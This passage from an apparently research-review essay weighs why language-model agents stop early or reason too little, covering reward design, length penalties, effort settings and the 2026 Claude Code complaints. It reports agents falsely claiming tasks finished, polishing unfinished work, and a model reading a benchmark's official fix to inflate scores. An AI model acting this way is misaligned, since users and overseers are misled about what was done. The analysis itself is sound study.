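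The comparison is less informative about the missing topics. Ma and Liu scored coverage only under the plain prompt, so the longer answers may have left the same gaps. They also raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7 when they changed the prompt. Temperature probably can't explain a change as large as the tripling of GPT-4o's essay, but it could explain smaller differences. Chance could also explain some of these, since there was only one pair of answers per request.

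A model can also omit things without trying to save effort, because small error rates add up over a long list of instructions. If a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each instruction, it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time. Ma and Liu cite an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o met all ten instructions only about 15% of the time. Asking the model to check its answer and fix what it had missed roughly doubled the success rate. The model was therefore able to do some of what it had omitted, but the omissions could as easily have been oversights as choices. The simulation in the block experiments accounts for errors adding up across the separate parts, so a low goal-directedness score is stronger evidence of withheld effort than a count of missing topics.

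### Rewards for apparent success

Training could lead agents to hold back effort even if no developer wanted it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this in 2026, mainly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He describes agents that stop early, claim to have finished and make sloppy work look good, mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results a program cannot easily check. He thinks the main cause is the way reinforcement learning grades such tasks.

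According to this argument, a grader that cannot tell a job done well from one that only looks done well gives both the same reward, so training does not select for real success. Looking successful usually takes less work, so a model trained this way should drift towards whatever produces the appearance of success. An agent does this when it opens 11 of 80 files and writes a report that appears to cover them all.

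However, a model is not more likely to use a method just because it takes less work. If both methods earn equal rewards, the grading does not favour either. Training favours the method with less work only if something makes the extra work count against the model, such as a length penalty or token limit, or if the appearance of success is easier to achieve reliably. Suppose an honest attempt passes the grader 70% of the time, because it sometimes fails or reports an awkward result, and a polished imitation passes 90% of the time. Training will then favour the imitation even if extra work is not penalised.

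Greenblatt also observes that models try extremely hard on difficult tasks when success is easy to check, but hardly seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks, where success is very hard to check. If this is right, a high effort cost across all tasks is a poor explanation. In terms of R × p(n) − c × n, the difference lies in the reward the model learned to expect, which an extra hour of work does not raise if the grader would not have noticed it. The agent appears to the user to be holding back because it spends effort only where its training rewarded it.

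The replies to Greenblatt mostly accept that the behaviour occurs but dispute how to interpret it. An employee of an AI company answered that current models will generally admit their mistakes when asked directly, and Greenblatt agreed. Another commenter compared the models to people in large organisations, who also win promotion by appearing competent. A third thought that many of the failures fall between problems of motive and problems of ability. Greenblatt says that he often cannot tell which is the cause. For example, Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished much less often than Opus 4.5, but he attributes most of that improvement to a change in capability, since Opus 4.6 can handle more text at once.

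One user complained that Claude would identify the right fix for a software problem, reject it as too large or slow, and apply a superficial patch instead. When the user insisted, Claude made the proper fix, usually in less time than the patch had taken. Claude was clearly able to do the work, but it may have overestimated the effort required rather than been reluctant to make it, since the patch saved no effort if the proper fix was quicker. These are anecdotes from heavy users, and nobody has counted how often such things happen.

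### Unwillingness or poor integration

All of this evidence relies on some version of the inference that a model which can do a step in one setting could have done it in another, which does not follow. Someone who can juggle and can ride a bicycle may be unable to do both at once. A model may likewise estimate one block's height well when that is its only task, but lose track of which blocks need more readings when it also has to plan a tower. Its low goal-directedness score would then be due to poor integration, the inability to combine skills, rather than unwillingness.

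Everitt and colleagues recognise that their method assumes the model understands how the parts fit together, so they checked the transcripts for this. The models nearly always had the right general approach, such as measuring first and then comparing arrangements. But to integrate the parts, a model must know the right order and also decide at each point whether the current step is complete.

They also tested whether longer text caused the shortfall, since language models often do worse as the text in front of them grows, and a larger task produces more of it. Within a single conversation, the researchers asked the Gemini models for the height of each block in turn before asking for the tower. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, and often came close to their performance on the separate parts. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions.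 Length alone therefore does not explain most of the shortfall.

This control rules out neither of the remaining explanations. When the experimenter asks for each height in turn, the model can no longer skip a measurement by moving on to the tower, so a reluctant model would improve. The model also no longer has to organise the work, so one with poor integration would improve too.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes how poor integration could look like impatience. The paper treats a language model's reasoning as a greedy policy, which picks whatever action looks best at the present step, and cites earlier evidence that models struggle to join simple reasoning steps into a coherent whole. A greedy agent that has measured each block once might start stacking because stacking visibly advances the tower, while another measurement seems to achieve nothing. Such an agent would measure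 too little even if measuring took no effort.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a newer benchmark, separates planning from execution more directly. It tests 14 models on 47 simulated cases based on the work of patient advocates, who help people obtain care. In one case, the agent must find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription and place the order. A run passes only if the agent achieves every required outcome without breaking a rule, such as the ban on sharing medical records without consent.

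Of the 1,053 runs that did not achieve every outcome, 71% ended because the agent declared the case finished while work remained. Only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Gemini 3.7 Flash never reached it in an incomplete run, and averaged 46 actions per case across all its runs. Judging by these figures alone, the agents seem unwilling to continue.

Vasudevan and colleagues then gave two of the models a verified route through each case. The pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. If the agents had been stopping early to avoid taking many actions, they should have kept doing so, since they still had to carry out the route. They may have stopped in the original runs because they did not know what was left to do. The benchmark hides the list of required outcomes, and 32% of the final reports that clearly claimed completion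 came from runs that had missed at least one required outcome.

However, a supplied route saves an agent the reasoning needed to find it, so an agent that was willing to act but reluctant to think would also do much better with one. Reasoning mattered here, because turning down the reasoning setting cut the pass rates to 10.6% for Gemini and 17.0% for Muse Spark. Both models normally ran at their high setting, so the result makes a reluctance to act unlikely but is weaker evidence against a reluctance to think.

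There is little sign that the agents broke rules to save effort. Vasudevan and colleagues compared successful runs by the same model on the same case and found that runs that broke a rule were on average six actions longer than runs that did not. Skipping the request for consent saved an agent one step, but the runs that broke a rule were shorter in only a third of the pairs.

Missing steps are common elsewhere too. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates tests of whether agents follow written procedures, found that 76% of failed checks across six models involved a tool call that the agent never made. The agents left steps out more often than they did them wrongly, but the count would be the same whether they forgot the call, failed to see that they needed it, or avoided it.

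### Evidence from reasoning models

The goal-directedness scores don't cover reasoning models, for which effort matters most. Everitt and colleagues tried some but left them out because the models often generated the environment's replies themselves instead of waiting for them.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model agent, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grid mazes with the whole map in view. They compared its moves with the best possible ones, not with its own measured abilities, and they warn that repeated failure on such a test may reflect limited capability. The model chose fewer optimal moves as the mazes grew and the walls became denser, which one would expect whether it was holding back effort or was unable to do better.

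In one variation, the maze contained a key that opened nothing. The model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. These mistakes added steps, so saving steps cannot explain them. However, the test covers only movement, and the model could still have been saving effort on the reasoning behind each move.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle related to the Game of 24, at increasing levels of difficulty. Error rates rose steeply, to more than 65% for Qwen3-8B at the N = 8 level, yet the models almost never declined a puzzle. They kept trying to reason through problems beyond their ability, despite explicit instructions not to. A model with a strong inclination to save effort and a fair idea of its chances should have declined, as the instructions allowed. These models may have had little inclination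 to save effort, misjudged their chances, or learned in training that an attempt sometimes earns a reward and a refusal never does.

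## The view that agents spend effort where it pays

An agent that doesn't use its full ability may be acting sensibly, because further reasoning isn't always worth the effort. Computer scientists and psychologists have worked out when a reasoner should stop, which gives a standard for judging what language models do.

### When another step is worth taking

Stuart Russell, the source of the story about the 80 files, studied this problem with Eric Wefald around 1990. They treated a piece of reasoning as an action. Thinking helps only if it leads the agent to a better choice, so the value of a computation is the improvement it is expected to make in that choice, minus what the agent loses by taking the time. The agent should keep reasoning while some computation has a positive value, and then act.

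Suppose success is worth 10 units of effort to an agent that is 70% sure of its answer, and a check would reveal the right answer for certain. The check raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, a gain of 3 units, so it is worth running if it takes less effort than that. If the agent is already 95% sure, the gain is only 0.5 units. A check that takes 1 unit is then a waste, and the agent allocates its effort correctly by answering at once with a short trace, even though it will be wrong one time in 20.

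The rule is harder to apply when checks are unreliable. Suppose there are two possible answers and each check independently points to the right one two times in three. An agent that is 70% sure of one answer won't switch after a single contrary result, because it would still be 54% sure. Two contrary results would make it switch, and running two checks raises its chance of being right to about 76%. An agent that looks only one step ahead would expect no gain from checking and stop too early. Russell and Wefald's practical methods relied on such short-sighted estimates because planning all future reasoning takes a lot of computation.

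Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied similar ideas to human thought in 2020, under the name resource rationality. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) describes a resource-rational agent as one that maximises expected utility minus the cost of computation. The first section's formula, R × p(n) − c × n, is a simple case. Resource rationality also applies to whole strategies, so a rule of thumb can be the best method if a more careful one takes more computation than its extra accuracy is worth.

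### Switching strategies as a puzzle grows

Hu and colleagues tested whether language models economise on reasoning even when there is no penalty for using more. Each puzzle lists several trials, and each trial gives the value, 0 or 1, of every candidate variable, along with an output. The model must find the two variables that determine the output through a known logical function, such as AND, which gives 1 only when both variables are 1.

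The model can test one pair at a time against all the trials, which Hu and colleagues call permutation. Or it can go through the trials one at a time and cross out the pairs that each trial rules out, which they call elimination. Elimination requires the model to keep track of all the surviving pairs.

The researchers varied the number of variables from 3 to 16, which raises the number of possible pairs from 3 to 120. They supplied the minimum number of trials needed to identify the right pair, plus zero to five extra. With ten logical functions and five puzzles for each combination, there were 3,000 puzzles in total. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3-Next-80B, along with a counterpart of each not trained as a reasoning model. Another language model labelled the strategy in each trace, and its labels matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 100.

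With three variables, the models mostly tested pairs one at a time. They shifted towards elimination as the number of variables rose, and slightly back towards testing pairs when given more trials. R1's traces grew linearly with the number of variables, although the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of that number. R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate, whereas its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, failed almost immediately when it had to answer without reasoning.

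The models used elimination less for XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of the two variables is 1, and for its opposite, XNOR. Qwen hardly used it at all. Hu and colleagues consider this a sensible way to save effort because, they say, each XOR trial rules out few pairs. But if every variable is 1 half the time, a trial rules out on average half of the wrong pairs under XOR and fewer than three-eighths under AND. XOR is harder because the model has to keep track of pairs, whereas under AND an output of 1 lets it cross out every variable that was 0. Keeping track of pairs may take a lot of effort, or it may be more than the model can do reliably.

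The experiment did not penalise models for reasoning more, and Hu and colleagues say the adaptation appeared without any training objective that rewarded or penalised computation. They conclude that resource rationality emerges by itself. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded correct answers, and elimination is more accurate when there are many variables. Hu and colleagues also concede that trace length may reflect the models' limited ability to keep track of intermediate results rather than a deliberate use of resources.

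### Token counts, human response times and difficulty

People take longer over harder problems, so their response times can be used to measure, independently of the model, how much thought a problem needs. De Varda and colleagues (2025) compared human response times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces on seven reasoning tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation averaged 0.57 across problems within a task and was 0.97 across tasks, though the second figure is based on only seven data points.

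Hu and Wang found positive correlations between people's response times and the token counts of two GPT-OSS models on six similar tasks, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91 within a task. People took longer over sums that required carrying when the numbers were written in digits, but not reliably longer when they were written in words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern.

Some of the match between human response times and model token counts could come from question length, since longer questions take people longer to read and give a model more to discuss. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length correlated with human response time at 0.67. After the researchers controlled for length, the correlation between response times and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts was still highly significant.

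Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, report a similar trend on 820 problems that require several kinds of reasoning at once. They estimated each problem's difficulty from how well dozens of model configurations scored on it. The average number of tokens, including those in the prompt, grew roughly exponentially with difficulty. The difficulty scale is logarithmic in the odds of success, so token use rose roughly as a power of the odds of failure, which is slower than exponential growth in those odds.

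Many of these problems are well beyond the strongest model, yet average token use kept rising with difficulty. On *OckBench*, nine OpenAI model settings also often used many tokens on problems that models rarely solve. These results contrast with the Apple puzzles, where token counts fell near collapse. They fit better with the Countdown results, where models almost never gave up on puzzles beyond their ability.

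### Longer traces without a cost

Harder problems often have more steps, so a rise in tokens with difficulty doesn't show that a model weighs effort against benefit. Someone doing long multiplication by hand writes more lines for bigger numbers without asking whether the next line is worth the effort, and a language model that writes out its working will do the same. The match with human response times doesn't show it either, because a sum that requires carrying gives both people and models an extra step.

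Some problems are hard because the solver has to notice one detail, not because they take many steps. In one GIM problem, the solver sees a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead and has to say which building hosted the meeting the letter describes. ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. A model might still write a long trace on such a problem if it follows a simple rule, such as continuing until the answer seems settled. Harder problems take longer to settle, so this rule also makes traces longer as difficulty rises, even if the model weighs neither the reward nor the effort.

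*Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) compares token use with the amount of work a problem requires. Each puzzle describes several people and then lists up to 250 conditional changes, such as a change of clothing for everyone who fits a description. It ends with a question about one person. The researchers counted the conditions and changes that an efficient solver would have to process, and divided each model's token count by that number.

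Tokens per unit of work fell as the workload rose in all 25 models. They would have stayed constant if the models had written out every step at the same length. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that models compress their reasoning on larger problems, which could be a way of saving effort. But any fixed amount of text, such as a restatement of the question, also adds fewer tokens per unit when the problem is larger. The limit of 32,768 tokens, which cut off some of the longest attempts, would also have lowered the figure.

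To detect whether an agent weighs effort against reward, a researcher has to hold the problem fixed and change the penalty for effort or the reward for success, as the formal tests in a later section do.

### Effort on easy and compound problems

If models put effort where it helped, they should at least not put more into an easy problem than into a harder version of it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tested this on ten open-weight models, using 40 seed problems with 30 versions each, where version n applies an operation n times. The rank correlation between version number and the number of tokens the model wrote was at least 0.96 for nine of the models and 0.875 for the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On language problems, that model's correlation was −0.35, so it tended to write less on the harder versions.

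The Decoder's headline about the study, *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, overstates the result. Nearly every model wrote more on harder versions of the benchmark's problems. A model that simply wrote out each repeated operation would do the same. The headline does fit one example, in which R1 used about 300 more tokens on a squaring question than on a compound question that asked it to sum and then square, and was less accurate on the squaring question. As The Decoder points out, the benchmark has few seed problems and includes no proprietary models.

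In their other, more demanding test, Zhang and colleagues joined 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics questions and compared the tokens a model spent on each pair with the total it spent on the two questions separately. They expected the two figures to be about equal, but the average gap was between 32% and 53% of that total, depending on the model. The two models trained to control their reasoning length did no better than some of the others.

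A rational agent need not put the same effort into both cases, although Zhang and colleagues treat the difference as a failure. Suppose the compound question earns the same reward as a single question, and only if both answers are right. If the agent has an 80% chance of getting the second part right, improving its chance on the first part is worth only 80% as much as it would be if that part were asked alone. The agent should therefore stop earlier on each part. The measure also counts gaps in either direction, so random variation in trace length would produce some gap even in a model that matched the total on average.

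Retraining provides better evidence of misallocation. Zhang and colleagues trained four small models on correct solutions chosen so that the compound trace was about as long as the two separate traces together. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points. Training on randomly chosen correct solutions from the same teacher model raised it by 1.7 to 3.0 points, so choosing solutions by length seems to have helped. The original models were apparently not using their tokens as well as they could, unless the retrained ones improved simply by writing more.

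Small models that work with images also use too many tokens on easy questions. In *When to Think and When to Look* (2025), turning on reasoning roughly doubled the median token count on these questions for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, even though it helped least on them.

### What higher effort settings buy

Stopping early is sensible only if further reasoning would have gained little, so the gain from extra effort matters when judging any of these traces. Patel and colleagues measured this gain for 11 models at several effort settings, on an ability scale where their whole leaderboard spans about three units. Moving from low to high effort raised Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.92 units and GPT-5.4 by 0.62. But GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 units when moving from high to extra-high effort, well within the margin of error.

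*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) reports the change in accuracy for several steps near the top of the effort range. Its efficiency score is this change divided by the growth in tokens, so dividing the change by the score gives the approximate growth.

| Model | Benchmark | Change of setting | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Tokens relative to the lower setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
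| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond (science) | High to extra-high | +0.3 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | High to extra-high | +1.3 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Medium to extra-high | +2.3 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Medium to extra-high | +1.5 | 5.9 times |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Medium to extra-high | −0.5 | 3.3 times |
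| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | High to maximum | −1.7 | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | High to maximum | +2.4 | 1.6 times |

The small changes should not be taken too literally, because AIME 2025 has only 30 questions and a gain of 2.3 points is less than one question. Still, it is fairly clear that near the top of the range, large increases in tokens add little accuracy, and a model that stopped sooner would usually lose very little.

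Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, looked at individual tasks, including long programming jobs. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort on 89 terminal tasks, it solved five that it had failed before but failed eight that it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Each task ran only once per setting, and the researchers found in repeated runs on another benchmark that such reversals occur about as often as chance would produce. The drop is therefore weak evidence that extra effort hurts performance.

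On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sun and colleagues describe the setting as acting like a fixed multiplier on computation. An agent that weighs each step should instead add few steps to an easy task at a higher setting, which is like a lower effort cost, c, in the formula, because there is little left to gain.

Hu and Wang found that the GPT-OSS models' token counts on arithmetic barely changed between effort settings. They interpret the setting as a ceiling on tokens, not a multiplier. The two studies used different models and very different tasks, so both descriptions could be right. The overspending that Sun and colleagues found is also easier to see in hindsight. Their agents spent more of their effort checking their work at higher settings, and some checking is worthwhile when an agent doesn't know whether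 it has solved the task.

Higher effort can also raise a model's score without improving its problem-solving. In one programming benchmark, the project's history contained the official fix, which GPT-5.6 Sol read on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

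To put effort where it improves results, an agent needs some idea of where that is. Sun and colleagues asked models to choose an effort setting from the task description alone, and the models did no better overall than random allocation. A simpler policy was to start at the lowest setting and retry at the highest only if an external check found the answer wrong. On the terminal tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4% compared with always using the highest setting. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt. The external check also determines when to raise the effort, so the result doesn't show that the model can judge for itself when more effort would help.

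Some developers penalise effort during training. Sun and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a penalty per token that depends on the effort setting, and that Moonshot penalised its Kimi K3 model for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. A model trained this way could learn to weigh the gain from another step against the penalty, or it could learn how long its traces should usually be at each setting.

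## The view that training leaves a habit of brevity

Developers who penalise long answers do so only during training, so no penalty applies when a user later gives the model a task. The weights that training adjusted still make some continuations more likely than others. On this view, an agent skips a step because training made it likely to stop at such points, without weighing effort against benefit at the time. In the first section's formula, R × p(n) − c × n, the penalty c was part of the training reward, and the trained agent need not apply it.

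Training can leave a model with a habit of writing long answers or short ones. Singhal told Nolan that the people who graded models' answers tended to prefer longer ones, because length looked like thoroughness, so models learned to keep writing. If models could learn to write long answers even when the extra words didn't help, they could learn to be brief in the same way once developers pushed for concise answers.

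### How a length penalty shortens reasoning

In a typical round of training, the model writes several answers to the same question. A program scores each answer and compares its score with the average of the others. Training then makes every token in an above-average answer more likely and every token in a below-average one less likely. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that if the score depends only on correctness, a correct answer of 50 tokens gets the same score as a correct answer of 2,000.

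Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, changed the score so that shorter correct answers earn more. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

1 − α × σ((length − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same question. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, giving 0.27 at −1 and 0.73 at +1. The developer chooses α, which sets how heavily length counts.

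Suppose the model answers a question correctly four times, twice in 2,000 tokens and twice in 4,000. The mean is 3,000 and the standard deviation 1,000. With α at 0.2, each short answer gets a reward of 0.95 and each long one 0.85. The other three answers average 0.88 for a short answer and 0.92 for a long one, so the short answers score above average and the long ones below. Training therefore makes the long answers less likely, along with any "wait, let me check" they contain, even though they were correct. It makes the short answers more likely, and these reach the marker that ends the trace sooner, so over thousands of questions the model learns to stop earlier.

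If two of the four answers had been wrong, both correct ones would have scored well above average, and length would have mattered little. The pressure to be brief is therefore strongest on questions the model already answers reliably. Some methods reduce this pressure. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes one, DRPO, that favours shorter correct answers but still makes every correct answer more likely.

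The mean length in Arora and Zanette's formula comes from the model's current answers, so it falls as they get shorter. An answer one standard deviation below the mean gets the same reward whether the mean is 3,000 tokens or 300, so training keeps pushing toward shorter answers after the unnecessary tokens are gone. The formula also sets no fixed penalty per token, so the model has no constant c to learn.

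Training of this kind can remove a step that improves accuracy. Suppose the 2,000-token answer is right 80% of the time, and another 2,000 tokens of checking would raise that to 85%. At the rewards above, the short answer earns 0.76 on average and the checked one 0.73, so training favours dropping the check. Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty preserves accuracy, but their proof assumes an idealised model that can learn to answer every question correctly with certainty, and so would not need to check its answers.

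A length penalty that also applies to wrong answers teaches the model to give up. If all the answers to a hard question are wrong, the shortest one scores highest, so training favours failing quickly. This habit could produce the fall in tokens that Shojaee and colleagues found on large puzzles, even if the model never judged a puzzle hopeless. This explanation is less likely for DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes training rewards for accuracy, format, avoiding mixed languages, general helpfulness and safety, but mentions none for brevity.

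### An accidental length bias

Even without a length penalty, training can favour short answers. DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares answers within a group much as described above and divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division biases the length of the model's answers.

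If two correct answers have the same score but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 4,000, dividing by length gives each token in the short answer four times as much encouragement. For wrong answers of the same lengths, it gives each token in the short one four times as much discouragement, so training does less to suppress long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula does not contain it.

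The overall effect in their experiment was longer answers. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with a corrected version. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the improvement in reward slowed. The correction restrained this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter. However, it removed division by the spread of scores as well as division by length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

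The direction of the bias depends on how often the model is right. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) says that GRPO favours shorter output when it trains only on correct answers and longer output when it trains only on wrong ones. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the two effects roughly balance in GRPO and matter more in a later algorithm, GSPO, but high accuracy still pushes towards short answers and low accuracy towards long ones.

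A model could therefore learn to write briefly on questions that resemble those it got right during training, and at length on the others. Its token counts would then rise with difficulty because of a line in the training code, although they would also rise in an agent that spends effort where it helps.

### Effects on accuracy

Arora and Zanette applied their penalty to two small models that had learned to reason by imitating R1. Training took 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. At α = 0.1, the larger model's average answer length on the MATH benchmark fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. At α = 0.2, its average answer length on the harder AIME 2024 competition fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2%. When asked what 1 + 1 is, the original model wrote more than a page, while a retrained one answered within a few tokens. Modest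 penalties seem to have removed mostly surplus text.

The heaviest penalty, α = 0.4, reduced accuracy more. Arora and Zanette think it shortened the answers faster than the model could adapt. They also found that a developer can penalize length far more heavily than intended. Many training algorithms divide each score's distance from the average by the spread of the scores. When every answer to a question is correct, the scores differ only because of the length penalty, so a smaller α shrinks the distance and the spread equally and leaves the result unchanged. When Arora and Zanette added this division, length and accuracy both dropped sharply.

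*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked models as they trained under a length penalty. Early on, a model's shorter answers were more often correct, so cutting length and improving accuracy went together, but this link weakened over time. Stronger penalties also lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. The paper concludes that such training can gradually move a model from cutting redundancy to thinking too little.

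Accuracy falls more when the model's answers are already short. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a model with one billion parameters began with answers averaging only 78.4 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, the average answer was 29.4 tokens long and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward on these questions still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the smaller length penalty outweighed the lost accuracy.

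In a small proof-of-concept study, Marjanović and colleagues trained models to keep their reasoning within a stated token budget and compared several ways of rewarding this. Their results suggest a trade-off between complying with the budget and answering accurately.

### Which steps go

Training a model to reason more briefly seems to cut checking and second thoughts more than the rest of the trace. *ExpThink* (2026) counted words that often mark hesitation or self-correction, such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively", before and after such training. The total count fell by 78.8%, and the count for "Wait" fell by 86%. The average number of reasoning steps fell less, from 218 to 81, so the model used these words about 43% less often per step. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%, which suggests that much of the hesitation was redundant.

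These figures compare the model before and after training, so they show which steps shrank most but not which disappeared first. Counting words also doesn't distinguish a real check from a verbal tic. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) examines four uses of "Wait" in a single trace. The first, at token 54, led the model to discover that it had misread the problem, and the second introduced a mild correction. The third came during a long stretch of confusion. The fourth reopened a step the model had already confirmed and wasted about 700 tokens. Training that makes "Wait" less likely everywhere would also remove the useful instances.

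Length penalties plausibly discourage checks more than other steps because checks rarely change the final answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that self-reflection mainly confirms an answer the model has already reached. In most training samples, then, skipping a check shortens the response without changing the final answer, and a length penalty rewards that. Skipping it does harm only in the less common samples where the check would have caught a mistake.

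Zeng and colleagues tried to preserve useful tokens by penalising only those their method classed as redundant. One version of the method cut an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's average answer from 6,252 tokens to 2,313, and accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.3%. But the tests capped answers at 8,192 tokens, and the original model averaged 7,737 on one benchmark. The cap had probably cut off many of its answers, so some of the accuracy gain may have come from finishing within the cap. With the same version, a smaller model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, lost 3.7 percentage points of accuracy.

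### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

When a finished product reasons too little, the cause may not be the model's training. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chip maker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. Nolan reports that she concluded the tool had become "lazy" because it broke off its reasoning early, avoided responsibility and chose the easiest action over the best one. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that her count of the times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for permission it did not need rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

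The audit covered nearly 235,000 tool calls, but its baseline was weak. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) appears to present the same analysis, with the same number of sessions and tool calls. Claude itself wrote it from the user's logs. According to benvanik, the decline began in February, but Claude had deleted the January logs, so only summary figures remained for the period before the decline.

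The analysis linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the update changed only the display, not the reasoning or its budget. If so, a count of visible reasoning would have fallen after the update even if the model was thinking as much as before.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three other changes.

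| Introduced | Change | Undone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 | 20 April |

To a user, the lower default would have looked like an agent holding back effort. The bug left Claude without a record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, which would have looked like an inability to keep track of the task. The word limits would have looked like a trained habit of brevity. The model's weights stayed the same in all three cases.

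The word limits cannot explain Laurenzo's findings, because Anthropic introduced them two weeks after her complaint, which VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates to 2 April. Nolan's article nevertheless lists an attempt to make the model more concise among the causes. The lower default fits the rise in early stopping during March. None of the three changes accounts for a decline in February, so either something else caused it or the sparse January record made it look worse than it was.

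Several weeks of internal tests found no loss from the word limits, but a broader set later included one evaluation on which the limits lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. The limits applied to the text between tool calls and the final response, with no mention of the reasoning trace. Anthropic says it used training as well as prompting to make Opus 4.7 less verbose, so an outsider who noticed terse behaviour in April could not have known how much came from each.

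Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the fault lay not in the models but in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and instructions. Cherny's reply to another user suggests that the harness was not the only cause. He read five transcripts in which every request had asked for high effort, so the default effort setting could not have caused the errors he found. The turns where Claude invented details, such as a software version, contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking, a Claude Code feature that let the model decide how much to reason on each turn, was allocating too little reasoning. The model may have had a habit of answering such requests at once, or it may have misjudged how hard they were.

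Researchers can largely avoid this problem by running the same task through the developer's API, with a fixed effort setting and their own instructions. Anthropic says its three changes did not affect the API.

### Telling a habit from a cost

The same training can make brevity a habit or leave the agent still weighing whether more reasoning is worth the effort, and both produce short traces under ordinary conditions. Researchers can tell them apart as they do with habits in rats, by checking whether behaviour changes when the incentives do. A later section describes such tests, including an experiment on type errors whose authors interpret the behaviour as a reflex.

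Training with a length penalty gives some reason to expect a habit of brevity. If every correct answer receives a reward of 1 and every token carries the same penalty, the model never has to adjust to changes in either. It can do well by learning how long to write on each kind of question, without representing the reward or the penalty.

The results in *Selective Latent Thinking* allow a rough check, because the penalty per token was constant. The table shows the model before training and after 50 steps. The average reward is accuracy minus 0.005 times the average number of tokens.

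| Benchmark | Tokens | Reduction in tokens | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.4 to 29.4 | 63% | 53.9% to 35.6% | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 97.3 to 39.5 | 59% | 15.3% to 8.1% | −0.33 to −0.12 |
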